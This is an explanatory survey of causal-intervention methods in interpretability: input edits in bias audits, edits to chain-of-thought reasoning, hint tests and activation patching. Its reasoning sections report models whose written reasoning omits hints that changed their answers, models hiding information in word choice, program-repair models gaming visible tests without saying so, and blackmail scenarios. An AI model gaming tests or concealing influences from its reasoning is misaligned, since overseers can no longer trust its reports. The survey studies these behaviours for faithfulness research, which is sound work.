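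Those large numbers come from inputs such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which the system would never receive. Training gives no direct information about the right output for such inputs, so a neural network's output may be arbitrary. This objection also applies to paired edits, since a photograph of clear weather with a very low barometer reading may be unlike anything in the training data. The edit does show how the network responds to that photograph, but the response may not matter for ordinary photographs.

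*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third approach, which includes the real-world causal relations between features. If x₂ causes x₁, then changing x₂ in the world changes the output through x₁, so x₂ gets half the credit. If x₁ causes x₂, or if they only share a common cause, changing x₂ has no effect on the output, so x₂ gets no credit.

These methods answer different questions. Suppose a bank's program uses income and ignores postcode, but the two are correlated. Changing only the postcode tests whether the program uses it, while conditioning on postcode is the way to predict the program's decisions from postcodes. Giving x₂ half the credit is reasonable if the question is how well x₂ predicts the output, but wrong if the question is whether x₂ is used.

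### What else an edit changes

Changing one input is straightforward when the inputs are separate numbers. An edit to a sentence or a picture can easily be fat-handed, altering tone, length or meaning along with its target. Even a name carries several kinds of information. Vohra and Ravikiran note that the names in their study suggest social class as well as race, and that their design cannot separate the two.

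UNMASK removes several patterns at once when they occur in the same text. In a test on online comments, removing mentions of race or ethnicity lowered the probability BERT assigned to a comment being toxic by 46 percentage points, but some of those edits may also have removed insults. When Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove one pattern and keep the others, nine of the ten patterns still passed.

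An edit can also do less than intended. In one example, about temples in Nepal, the original second sentence contains "neither" and "no one", which GPT-4o replaced with "cannot" and "unknown". The code classified the new version as free of negation because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats "cannot" like "can't", such edits will lead to an underestimate of how much BERT relies on negation.

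One can check for side effects by making a similar edit that leaves the target feature in place. If rewriting a sentence but keeping its negation changes the classifier's answer as much as removing the negation did, the negation probably wasn't responsible.

### What a null result covers

Finding no effect rules out only effects large enough for the experiment to detect. To find out how large that was, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial bias to some of their rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. With extra data, they ruled out a penalty for Black names above 0.052 places in the hiring rankings, but not in the loan or emergency care rankings.

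The result also depends on which inputs the audit uses. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 base applications in each field. Suppose a model rejects unfamiliar names only when the applicant has a gap in employment. An audit that uses only applicants with unbroken careers will miss this, however many names it tests. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of the job advertisement can trigger bias, so a null result with one style of advertisement may not hold for another. Other signals of race may affect a model's decisions even when names don't. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that dialect alone can lead models to make racist decisions.

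Redundant information can hide an effect too. Ravuru and Srivastava tested words such as "terrible" and "excellent" in classifiers of film reviews. None of the eight patterns they could test on long reviews counted as exploited, and removing them changed the average probability by less than one point. They had expected this because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. They took the result as a sign that UNMASK doesn't flag legitimate cues.

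But a long review usually expresses its verdict in several ways, and the edits had to preserve that verdict. A classifier could use every one of those words and still give the same answer when one of them is removed. When the researchers erased the directions in BERT's internal state that corresponded to these patterns, its accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. This intervention is much broader than deleting a word, but the result suggests that the classifier did depend on this kind of information.

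## Editing a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning usually supports the answer. This could be because the model used the reasoning to reach the answer, or because the question determines both. In the second case, the model might get the answer directly from a familiar question and write reasoning that merely justifies it.

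Let Q be the question, C the written reasoning and A the answer. The possible arrows are

Q → C, Q → A and C → A.

If the question affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, then the question is a confounder and the agreement between reasoning and answer is spurious. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) compares several causal graphs, with the model's instructions in place of the question. In one, the instructions affect the answer only through the reasoning. In another, the instructions are a common cause of both, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) says the reasoning in the common-cause graph resembles an explanation of a hidden belief.

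To test whether a model's written reasoning (C) affects its answer (A), a researcher can set C directly and leave the question (Q) unchanged. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and for both, the reasoning matches the answer 98 times. The researcher then replaces every piece of reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer. If the first model changes 90 of its answers and the second changes 5, only the first depends much on its written reasoning.

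If Q includes everything in the prompt, it is the only confounder in an ordinary language model. The model computes each word from the text so far, plus a random draw, so nothing else affects both C and A. A researcher could therefore also ask the same question many times and compare the answers that follow different reasoning. But a model that nearly always reasons towards the right answer will provide few examples of reasoning towards a wrong one, and two arguments the model writes itself differ in many ways. Editing lets the researcher change a single step.

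### Four kinds of edit

| Edit to the reasoning | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the answer | Whether the answer needs the missing part |
| Insert an error | Whether the answer depends on the content of that step |
| Paraphrase it | Whether the answer depends on wording as well as meaning |
| Substitute reasoning that leads to a known different answer | Whether the model follows the reasoning to that answer |

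In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Paraphrasing matters because a model can hide information in its choice of words, as Roger and Greenblatt showed. If the answers stay the same after a paraphrase, they probably didn't rely on information hidden this way.

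Substituting a step with a known consequence gives the clearest result. Suppose a prompt contains these facts about invented people:

- Tavo's teacher is Mirel, and Mirel's teacher is Sorn.
- Brell's teacher is Dask.

A researcher asks a model for the teacher of Tavo's teacher. The model writes "Step 1: Mirel" and answers Sorn, who is Mirel's teacher. The researcher changes the step to "Brell" and lets the model continue. If it now answers Dask, who is Brell's teacher, it has used the edited step. If it still answers Sorn, it has ignored or corrected the edit. Any other answer suggests that the edit confused it. If the researcher doesn't know which answer should follow from the edited step, they can't tell whether the model used the edit or was confused by it, because both produce a wrong answer.

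The researcher also has to delete everything after the edited step. Finished reasoning often ends by stating the answer, and *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given such reasoning tend to copy that answer instead of retracing the steps. An error inserted in the middle may then have no effect on the model's answer, even if the model relied on that step when it wrote the original reasoning.

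### Hints test whether the reasoning reports an influence

Another kind of test edits the question instead of the reasoning. Also in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by an authority figure. These features changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats hint tests like this one and edits to the reasoning as separate lines of work.

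A hint test compares a model's responses to a question with and without a hint, and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. It shows whether the reasoning mentions an influence, not whether the reasoning produces the answer. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a false argument for one option, and the argument then leads it to choose that option. The answer depends on the reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. A model could also mention the hint but get its answer directly from the prompt, in which case editing the reasoning wouldn't change the answer.

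Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that favoured a wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. One hint only reordered the options, so he left it out of the main analysis. The other five changed 10,276 answers. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. Separately, he searched the reasoning for keywords and, where the search found nothing, had three other models vote.

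| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Sonnet | Acknowledged, by second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

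Sonnet classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of cases overall. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. A keyword search gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two methods differ most on the professor hint, perhaps because the keyword search counts any mention of an expert's view, while Sonnet had to assess whether the argument relied on it.

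Some of the changes may not be due to the hint. Almost any added text can alter a few answers, and some of those will change to the hinted option by chance. In those cases, there is no influence to report in the reasoning. This matters most for the claim about an earlier conversation, because that claim changed only about 11% of answers. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead would show how many answers change without the hint.

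The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 74.8% of the time in Young's study, but only 39% of the time in an earlier one by Chen and colleagues. Young says the likely reasons are that his hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have been updated.

A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but the gap could also arise because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, somebody who reads only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

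### Changing a step to change the answer

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used chains of lookups like the one about teachers, with invented words and two to six steps. They replaced one of the model's stated steps with a different entity, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, changed its answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of 873 cases.

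Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran a second test on the same questions. They left the text unchanged and replaced part of the network's internal state at the step with the state from a run that contained the other entity. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they replaced the state at a random position. In matched cases, 111 edits worked only when made in the text and 14 only when made in the internal state. They conclude that editing text overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps, especially on the easiest questions, where the gap was 20 points.

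This conclusion depends on what one wants to measure. Editing the text directly tests whether the written text affects the answer. The internal test measures only whether the answer depends on the network's representation of that step, and it misses some real dependence. Even when the researchers overwrote the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time, so part of the gap may come from the limits of the technique.

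The smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed text edits 67.6% of the time and internal edits 54.8%. Its internal score fell from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step questions, and its text score also fell. The larger model's internal score stayed between 75% and 79% at every number of steps.

### Harder questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, reached a different conclusion about difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted the later steps and let the model continue. The table shows how often it then gave a wrong answer.

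| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Academic subjects (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Before any edits, Gemma answered 86.5% of the school maths questions correctly, 74.8% of the academic ones and 57.9% of the hard ones. Jia and Mu conclude that a model can ignore its written reasoning on easy questions but depends on it more as the questions approach the limit of its ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a model trained to reason, followed errors less often and didn't show the same steady rise.

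The edits in the school maths column changed a number or an operation, while those in the other two columns were verbal arguments for a wrong option. To separate the effect of the kind of edit from that of difficulty, Jia and Mu swapped the two kinds. Verbal arguments for a wrong number misled Gemma on only 6.5% of school maths attempts, while changed numbers misled it on 64.5% of attempts at a harder arithmetic task. Among the academic subjects, where the format and the kind of edit stayed the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a set of questions on global facts.

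The paper also reports that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation its statistical model explains. But that model measures difficulty by which set a question came from, so any other difference between the sets would also count as difficulty. The comparison within the academic subjects is better evidence.

Human annotators found fewer misled answers than the automatic labels did, particularly in BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, they put the rate there at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The three sets ranked in the same order under both methods, with the annotators finding 15% for the academic subjects and none for school maths.

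The two studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer. A model is more likely to go wrong on a hard question after any disturbance, although they did find that misled continuations repeated more of the inserted words than other continuations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the answer that follows from the edited step. A model reaches that answer only if it completes every later step correctly, which a weak model is less likely to do in a long chain. A model could therefore use the edited step as much on long questions as on short ones and still score lower on the long ones.

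On easy questions, Qwen3-4B followed the edited text more than 90% of the time in two-step lookups, while Gemma hardly ever followed it in school maths. Different scoring doesn't explain this gap. The models and the tasks both differed, and neither study tested which mattered. Gemma may have been able to recover a changed number from the word problem, while the lookup prompt may have encouraged Qwen to continue from the last stated name.

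### Would the model have written that?

A handwritten edit may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model uses its own reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this in scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had almost no effect on what the model did. The effects were larger when the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose ones with the intended meaning.

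This resampling doesn't reintroduce confounding by Q, because the next sentence is a random draw once the text so far is fixed. But sentences with the intended meaning may share other features, such as a more decisive tone, and those could also affect the outcome. *LIFT* (2025) uses less compute by having the model rewrite an irrelevant fact in the style of the step it replaces. This removes differences in style, but the new step is irrelevant to the argument.

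Jia and Mu accept that the errors they insert are unnatural. They reply that models increasingly continue from text they didn't write, including search results, the output of other programs and reasoning that a person has edited. For those uses, they argue, what matters is how a model responds to an error it didn't write. Their reply doesn't cover the claim that a model ignores reasoning it wrote itself.

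A model may also detect an error and correct it, so the answer stays the same even though the model read the step closely. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent disregard from correction by having another language model label each continuation, but the labels depended heavily on its instructions. Among answers that stayed correct, the share labelled as silent disregard ranged from 4% to 89%. Human annotators agreed with each other much more, and they classed as disregard many cases originally labelled as corrections.

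*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) study detection by asking models whether somebody has altered their earlier text. Even without knowing how often models detect edits, we know that when a model detects an inserted error and corrects it, the answer looks less dependent on the reasoning than it is. Correction can't explain a change to exactly the answer that the edit implies.

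Redundant reasoning causes a bias in the same direction. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time. Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% on school maths with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet deleting any one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Its answers depended on writing out some reasoning, but rarely on any single sentence of it.

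When a sentence was deleted from its written reasoning, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on a film review only 0.1% of the time. Redundancy could explain this, because if the model had two independent routes to its verdict, deleting a sentence from one would leave the other. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation on the grounds that the model would need 1,000 independent routes, but two would be enough. Deleting sentences from both routes at once would test for redundancy, although the model could still reach its verdict from the review itself.

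### When is the answer fixed?

Reasoning that a model writes after it has settled on an answer cannot have produced that answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each answer at the end of every reasoning step. The leading answer typically changed for a while and then stabilized, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

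This finding concerns the later steps, and the earlier ones may still have determined the answer. Other work suggests that a model sometimes has its answer from the start. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal state whether it would call an external tool, sometimes before it wrote any reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the final answer was readable early for the relatively easy MMLU questions but emerged only gradually for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

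However, reading an answer from the model's internal state is observational. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to find patterns that predict the answer, but a pattern can predict the answer without causing it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe placed just before the model mentions an option may be detecting the coming mention. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) asked models for their answer partway through arithmetic reasoning. Their answers usually became stably correct only near the end.

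Two other studies found that the answer came late. *The Last Word Often Wins* stopped models after their first step and found that the models could give the right answer in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that decides whether to act or abstain, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the score was 0.64 to 0.68, little better than the 0.63 obtainable from the input text alone. At the end it rose to 0.98.

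Edits at different points give more direct evidence. In Jia and Mu's study, an error inserted a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for an error three quarters of the way through. Part of this drop occurs because fewer steps remain in which to go wrong after a late error. Many answers were evidently still open to change three quarters of the way through, though a model could have settled on an answer and then abandoned it when the inserted text contradicted it.

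### Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, combined hints with edits to test how training affects the arrows. They rewarded a small model, Gemma 3 1B, for correct answers to arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, which was right 75% of the time, so the model could score 75% by copying it. Under ordinary training, accuracy levelled off near that figure. The model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number.

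The researchers then changed the number either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers. If s_C is the shift from editing the reasoning and s_Q the shift from editing the prompt, their index is

(s_C − s_Q) / (s_C + s_Q).

Shifts of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, give −0.5, which means the prompt has more influence. Ordinary training made the index increasingly negative as the model learned to take the answer directly from Q.

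They also tried four altered forms of training. One stopped the model from using the prompt directly when it computed an answer's probability during each learning update, so it relied mainly on the reasoning. Another, CoT Gradient, let only the reasoning text contribute directly to changes in the network. Both kept the index near or above zero. With all four, the reasoning contained the guessed number far more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

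In other tasks, models still used the shortcut, but it was easier to see in their reasoning. Models rewarded for repairing programs learned to store the expected outputs of the visible tests, and their programs passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. This trick almost never appeared in the reasoning after ordinary training, but it appeared much more often with three of the altered methods. On mathematics problems, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without any hints and then tested it with wrong ones. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary training followed the hints about equally often. When the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, its reasoning contained the hinted value about 90% of the time, whereas such mentions became rarer over the course of ordinary training.

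One of their checks suggests that a model that acknowledges hints more often does not necessarily depend more on its reasoning. Among answers that a hint had changed, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Yet when the researchers blocked each model's access to its reasoning, Qwen's answers shifted less. Jia and colleagues treat this as a fault in the measure, since they expected Qwen to depend more on its reasoning. But a model can report a hint accurately and still derive its answer directly from the prompt.

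## Changing a network's internal states

Each layer of a neural network passes a long list of numbers, its internal state, to the next layer. Researchers can read every number, set any of them exactly and run the same input again. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers can therefore test claims about neural networks more strictly than claims about brains, economies or the weather. However, it is difficult to find out what the numbers represent.

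Consider an invented network that reads the start of a sentence, such as "The woman next to the counter", and chooses between "is" and "are". It has two neurons of interest:

- The gender neuron is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one.
- The number neuron is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one.

The network chooses "are" when the number neuron is positive, and nothing later in the network reads the gender neuron. The graph is

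gender neuron ← sentence → number neuron → verb.

### What a probe can show

Probes, the small classifiers that can predict a model's answer from its internal state, can also detect features of the input. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. In the invented network, a probe for the subject's gender would always be right, although gender never affects the verb. The probe's accuracy shows that the state contains the subject's gender, but not that the network uses it.

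If most feminine subjects in a data set were plural and most masculine ones were singular, the gender neuron would predict whether the verb is singular or plural, much as a barometer predicts storms without causing them.

Correlations in the training data can also affect what a probe detects. If most of the positive sentences are about science, a probe trained to detect positive sentiment may partly detect science. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then made some labels correlate, for instance by adding more positive sentences about science. Probes identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, but less well beyond that.

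### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes part of the internal state, much as neuroscientists study a brain region by seeing what people can no longer do after damage to it. Researchers may replace the values with zero, their average over many inputs, or the values from an unrelated input, or they may add noise to them. Setting the gender neuron to 0 never changes the verb, while setting the number neuron to 0 makes every verb singular. A researcher who tested the number neuron only on singular subjects would see no change and might conclude that the network doesn't use it.

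Steering pushes the state in a chosen direction. For example, adding 2 to the number neuron turns "is" into "are" for singular subjects. This is a soft intervention because the neuron's value still depends on the sentence. Fixing the value at 1 would remove that dependence, which makes it a hard intervention. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda et al., 2022) treats hard interventions as the special case of soft interventions in which a variable's new rule is a constant.

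Activation patching copies part of the network's state from one run, the source, into another, the base. Copying the number neuron from a sentence about keys into a sentence about one key changes the verb to "are", while copying the gender neuron changes nothing. If copying one component changes the output as much as changing the whole input would, that component carries the whole effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used patching to replace the internal state at one step of a model's reasoning.

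Patching uses a value that occurred in a real run, while zeroing an activation or adding a large vector to it may produce a value that has never occurred. But the patched value may never have occurred together with the rest of the base state.

### Searching for the right coordinates

Real networks rarely devote one neuron to one concept. A concept more often corresponds to a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons, and a single neuron takes part in many such mixtures. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates, and patch the state in the new coordinates. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the operation in a form equivalent to

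h_new = φ⁻¹[(I − D) φ(h_base) + D φ(h_source)].

Here h is the internal state, φ is the alignment map, and I leaves every coordinate as it is. D keeps the coordinates meant to represent the variable and sets the others to zero. The formula takes those coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, then converts the result back into neuron activations. If φ changes nothing, this is the same as patching individual neurons.

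In 2023 Geiger and others introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the map from examples. Suppose a researcher thinks a network adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one when the last digits add up to more than 9.

1. The researcher writes this method down as an algorithm with a variable for the carry, and decides which layer to search and how many coordinates may represent the carry.
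2. She picks a base and a source, such as 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and 18 + 11, which doesn't.
3. She works out what the algorithm would answer for the base with the source's carry. Without its carry, 27 + 64 comes to 81 instead of 91.
4. She patches the network's state with the current map, lets the network continue and records the probability it gives to 81.
5. A training procedure adjusts the map to raise this probability over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
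6. She tests the finished map on new pairs and counts how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A high score means the researcher can control the network's answers as if it had a carry variable in those coordinates. However, step 5 is a search for any map that produces the right answers, whether or not the network normally computes its answers that way.

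### Features that match by correlation

Researchers who don't have an algorithm in mind often use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network. Its encoder turns the internal state into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and its decoder rebuilds the state by adding up one direction for each active feature. When researchers already know a concept's direction, they usually count the concept as found if some feature's decoder direction is close enough to it. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones, and they generally ignore the sign.

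Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used interventions to check such matches. He trained a tiny network to compress 32 known signals into 8 numbers. It represented 22 well and dropped the others. He trained two autoencoders on the network's internal states, a good one that allowed 4 active features at a time and a deliberately poor one that allowed 13. He then presented each signal alone, switched off its matching feature, and compared the drop in that signal with the average change in the others.

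| | Good autoencoder | Poor autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Signals with a match of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched, but the feature never switched on | 2 | 3 |
| Typical effect on the signal, relative to others | 134 times | 68 times |

Both failures in the good autoencoder had a similarity above 0.999. They arose because the small network had stored pairs of signals in opposite directions along the same line. The autoencoder learned a single feature for one such pair, signals 1 and 8. Its encoder passed only positive values, so the feature switched on for signal 1 but never for signal 8. Monitoring the feature would therefore always miss signal 8, and switching it off had no effect on that signal. But when Bal forced the feature in the opposite direction, signal 8 rose about 310 times as much as the other signals moved on average.

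The table comes from a repeat of the audit. In the original run, 17 of the poor autoencoder's 22 matched features never switched on. The abstract presents this 77% as a share of features that had passed the 0.90 bar, although the 17 include matches that fell below it and Bal names only one that passed. The original poor autoencoder recovered only about a tenth of the signals at that bar, while the retrained one recovered 18 of 22, so neither failure rate is a stable estimate.

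He also audited a published autoencoder for GPT-2, using 83 concepts and a lower matching threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features never activated. Seven matches in one layer are too few to show how common the problem is in language models. The matches also depend on estimated concept directions, because nobody knows the true ones.

Mueller and colleagues tested for the opposite failure, in which a feature affects too much. They studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using several kinds of sparse autoencoder. Most features correlated with only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several features. From correlation alone, one would expect steering a feature to change only its own concept.

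For each concept, they set the best-matching feature to five times its highest value in training and measured how far this shifted every concept. Their selectivity score divides the shift in the intended concept by the total shift in unrelated ones. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training data. The total covers about eight unrelated concepts, so at a score of 0.25 a typical one moved roughly half as much as the intended concept, and at 0.84 about 15% as much.

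Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the unwanted shifts came from individual features rather than from interactions between them. Each feature affected several concepts, which makes steering it a fat-hand intervention. Five times the training maximum is a very strong intervention, and a weaker one might be more selective. Mueller and colleagues also measured the effects with probes on the last layer, so some of the shifts may not have appeared in the models' text.

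### A patch that creates a dependence

Both studies found interventions that had too little effect or too many effects. An intervention can also make a variable appear to control something it never affects in the unaltered network.

In the invented network, the gender neuron's value comes first in each state. A masculine singular subject gives the state (−2, −1), and a feminine singular subject gives (2, −1). Both produce "is". Suppose a researcher thinks a feminine subject makes the verb plural, and patches along the diagonal, the direction in which both neurons rise equally.

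Any state is the sum of a part along the diagonal and a part at right angles to it:

- masculine: (−2, −1) = (−1.5, −1.5) + (−0.5, 0.5)
- feminine: (2, −1) = (0.5, 0.5) + (1.5, −1.5)

Patching the feminine state into the masculine one keeps (−0.5, 0.5) and replaces the diagonal part with (0.5, 0.5). The result is (0, 1). The number neuron is now positive, so the network outputs "are". Patching in the other direction gives (0, −3) and leaves the verb singular. These results make it seem that gender controls number.

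The source and the base both had −1 in the number neuron, and neither would have produced a plural verb. Patching along the diagonal added half of the difference of 4 between their gender neurons to the number neuron. That connection between gender and number exists only in the patch. Copying the whole feminine state would have given (2, −1) and the verb "is", so the plural verb resulted from copying only part of the state.

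Here the researcher's hypothesis is easy to refute, because the unpatched network produces "The woman next to the counter is". The same problem is harder to notice when the hypothesis correctly predicts the unpatched network's outputs.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a parasite feature as one that an alignment map assembles from two unrelated directions. The internal states separate into two groups, such as masculine and feminine, along one direction, and moving the state along the other changes the output. The paper proves that if the groups are far enough apart, some reversible linear map can make the grouping appear to control the output, even if the network never connects the two.

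The condition on distance is easier to follow through the map's job. Let the map turn each unit of difference along the separating direction into k units of movement along the steering direction. It has to meet two requirements:

- A patch between groups must be able to change the output. If the groups lie beyond d and −d, their members differ by more than 2d. The output settles beyond s and −s, and no state starts further than m from the middle, so a movement of m + s is always enough. This requires k × 2d to be at least m + s.
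- A patch within a group must not change the output. If members of a group differ by at most w, and every state is at least g away from the thresholds, this requires k × w to be less than g.

A suitable k exists when

g / w > (m + s) / 2d,

which is the theorem's condition. Suppose the gender neuron varied between 1.9 and 2.1 in size instead of always being 2. Then d is about 1.9, w is 0.2, g and m are about 1 and s is close to 0. Any k from about 0.26 to 5 would work, and the diagonal has a k of 0.5.

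The diagonal is only a rotation of the original coordinates, and Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so in this network it can transfer at most half of the difference in gender to the number neuron. If the gender neuron were only −0.5 or 0.5, a rotation could raise the number neuron from −1 to at most −0.5, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can read from one direction and write to another with any strength, so it could triple the difference of 1 and raise the number neuron from −1 to 2.

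They looked for such features in two real models. In Pythia-1b, they trained a map to make the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have and the model doesn't follow. All the subjects were singular. A rotation had some effect, and adding a linear adjustment to just two of the rotated coordinates made it strong.

The other task was two-digit addition. A 2025 benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible part of how Llama-3.1-8B adds, but attempts to find it with rotations had failed. Using the same small adjustment, Sutter and colleagues could change the model's answers as the carry hypothesis predicts. Someone who reported only this success could easily have claimed to have found the carry.

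They then moved the state to many points in the two adjusted coordinates and recorded the output at each. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while answers rose or fell by 10 along the other. The model's ordinary states all lay in a middle region where the answers didn't change. When they repeated this with real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

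Removing both coordinates reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates from the same layer left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop was slightly larger than random removal would usually cause, but still small. A model that lost its only record of the carry and always added without one would fail on every sum that needs a carry, which is 45% of sums if all last digits are equally common.

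Language models sometimes compensate for a missing component, so this ablation is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use these coordinates. The ablation also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model may represent the carry in a way that no linear map can isolate.

In a further test, the same method made the carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10. No theory of addition predicts this, so the signal's ability to change answers by 10 is weak evidence that the model uses it to carry.

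### Which departures from normal are harmful?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2024) had already described a similar illusion, in which a patch combines a direction that later layers ignore with a dormant one that affects the output but doesn't normally vary between inputs. Makelov and colleagues regarded the result as unfaithful to the network because it relied on a direction that has no effect.

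Wu and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that a patch may change a state along directions that don't affect the output and still be correct. Suppose another network records the subject's grammatical number in two neurons, with (−1, −1) for singular and (1, 1) for plural, and later layers read only the second. Patching a plural state into a singular one along the diagonal gives (1, 1), the same state that a plural subject produces. The change to the first neuron has no effect on the output, but the patch still correctly switches the subject from singular to plural.

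Wu and colleagues are right that using an ignored direction isn't enough to discredit a patch. The gender patch fails because it changes the verb through a connection the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues therefore define parasite features by the lack of a causal relation between the two directions, and count the earlier illusions as a special case. Their definition is harder to apply because researchers often run the experiment to find out whether two directions are causally related.

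Grant and colleagues ask instead whether a network would normally produce the states that patching creates. Often it would not. If the normal states for some class fill a circle of radius r around the origin, patching one coordinate from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle. They found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search, create such abnormal states.

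A departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it, at least for claims about the network's output. It can be harmful if it activates part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small network with four inputs and three hidden units. It chooses class A if any hidden unit is active and class B otherwise. Each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
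- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The normal states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The normal states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. No normal state activates unit 3.

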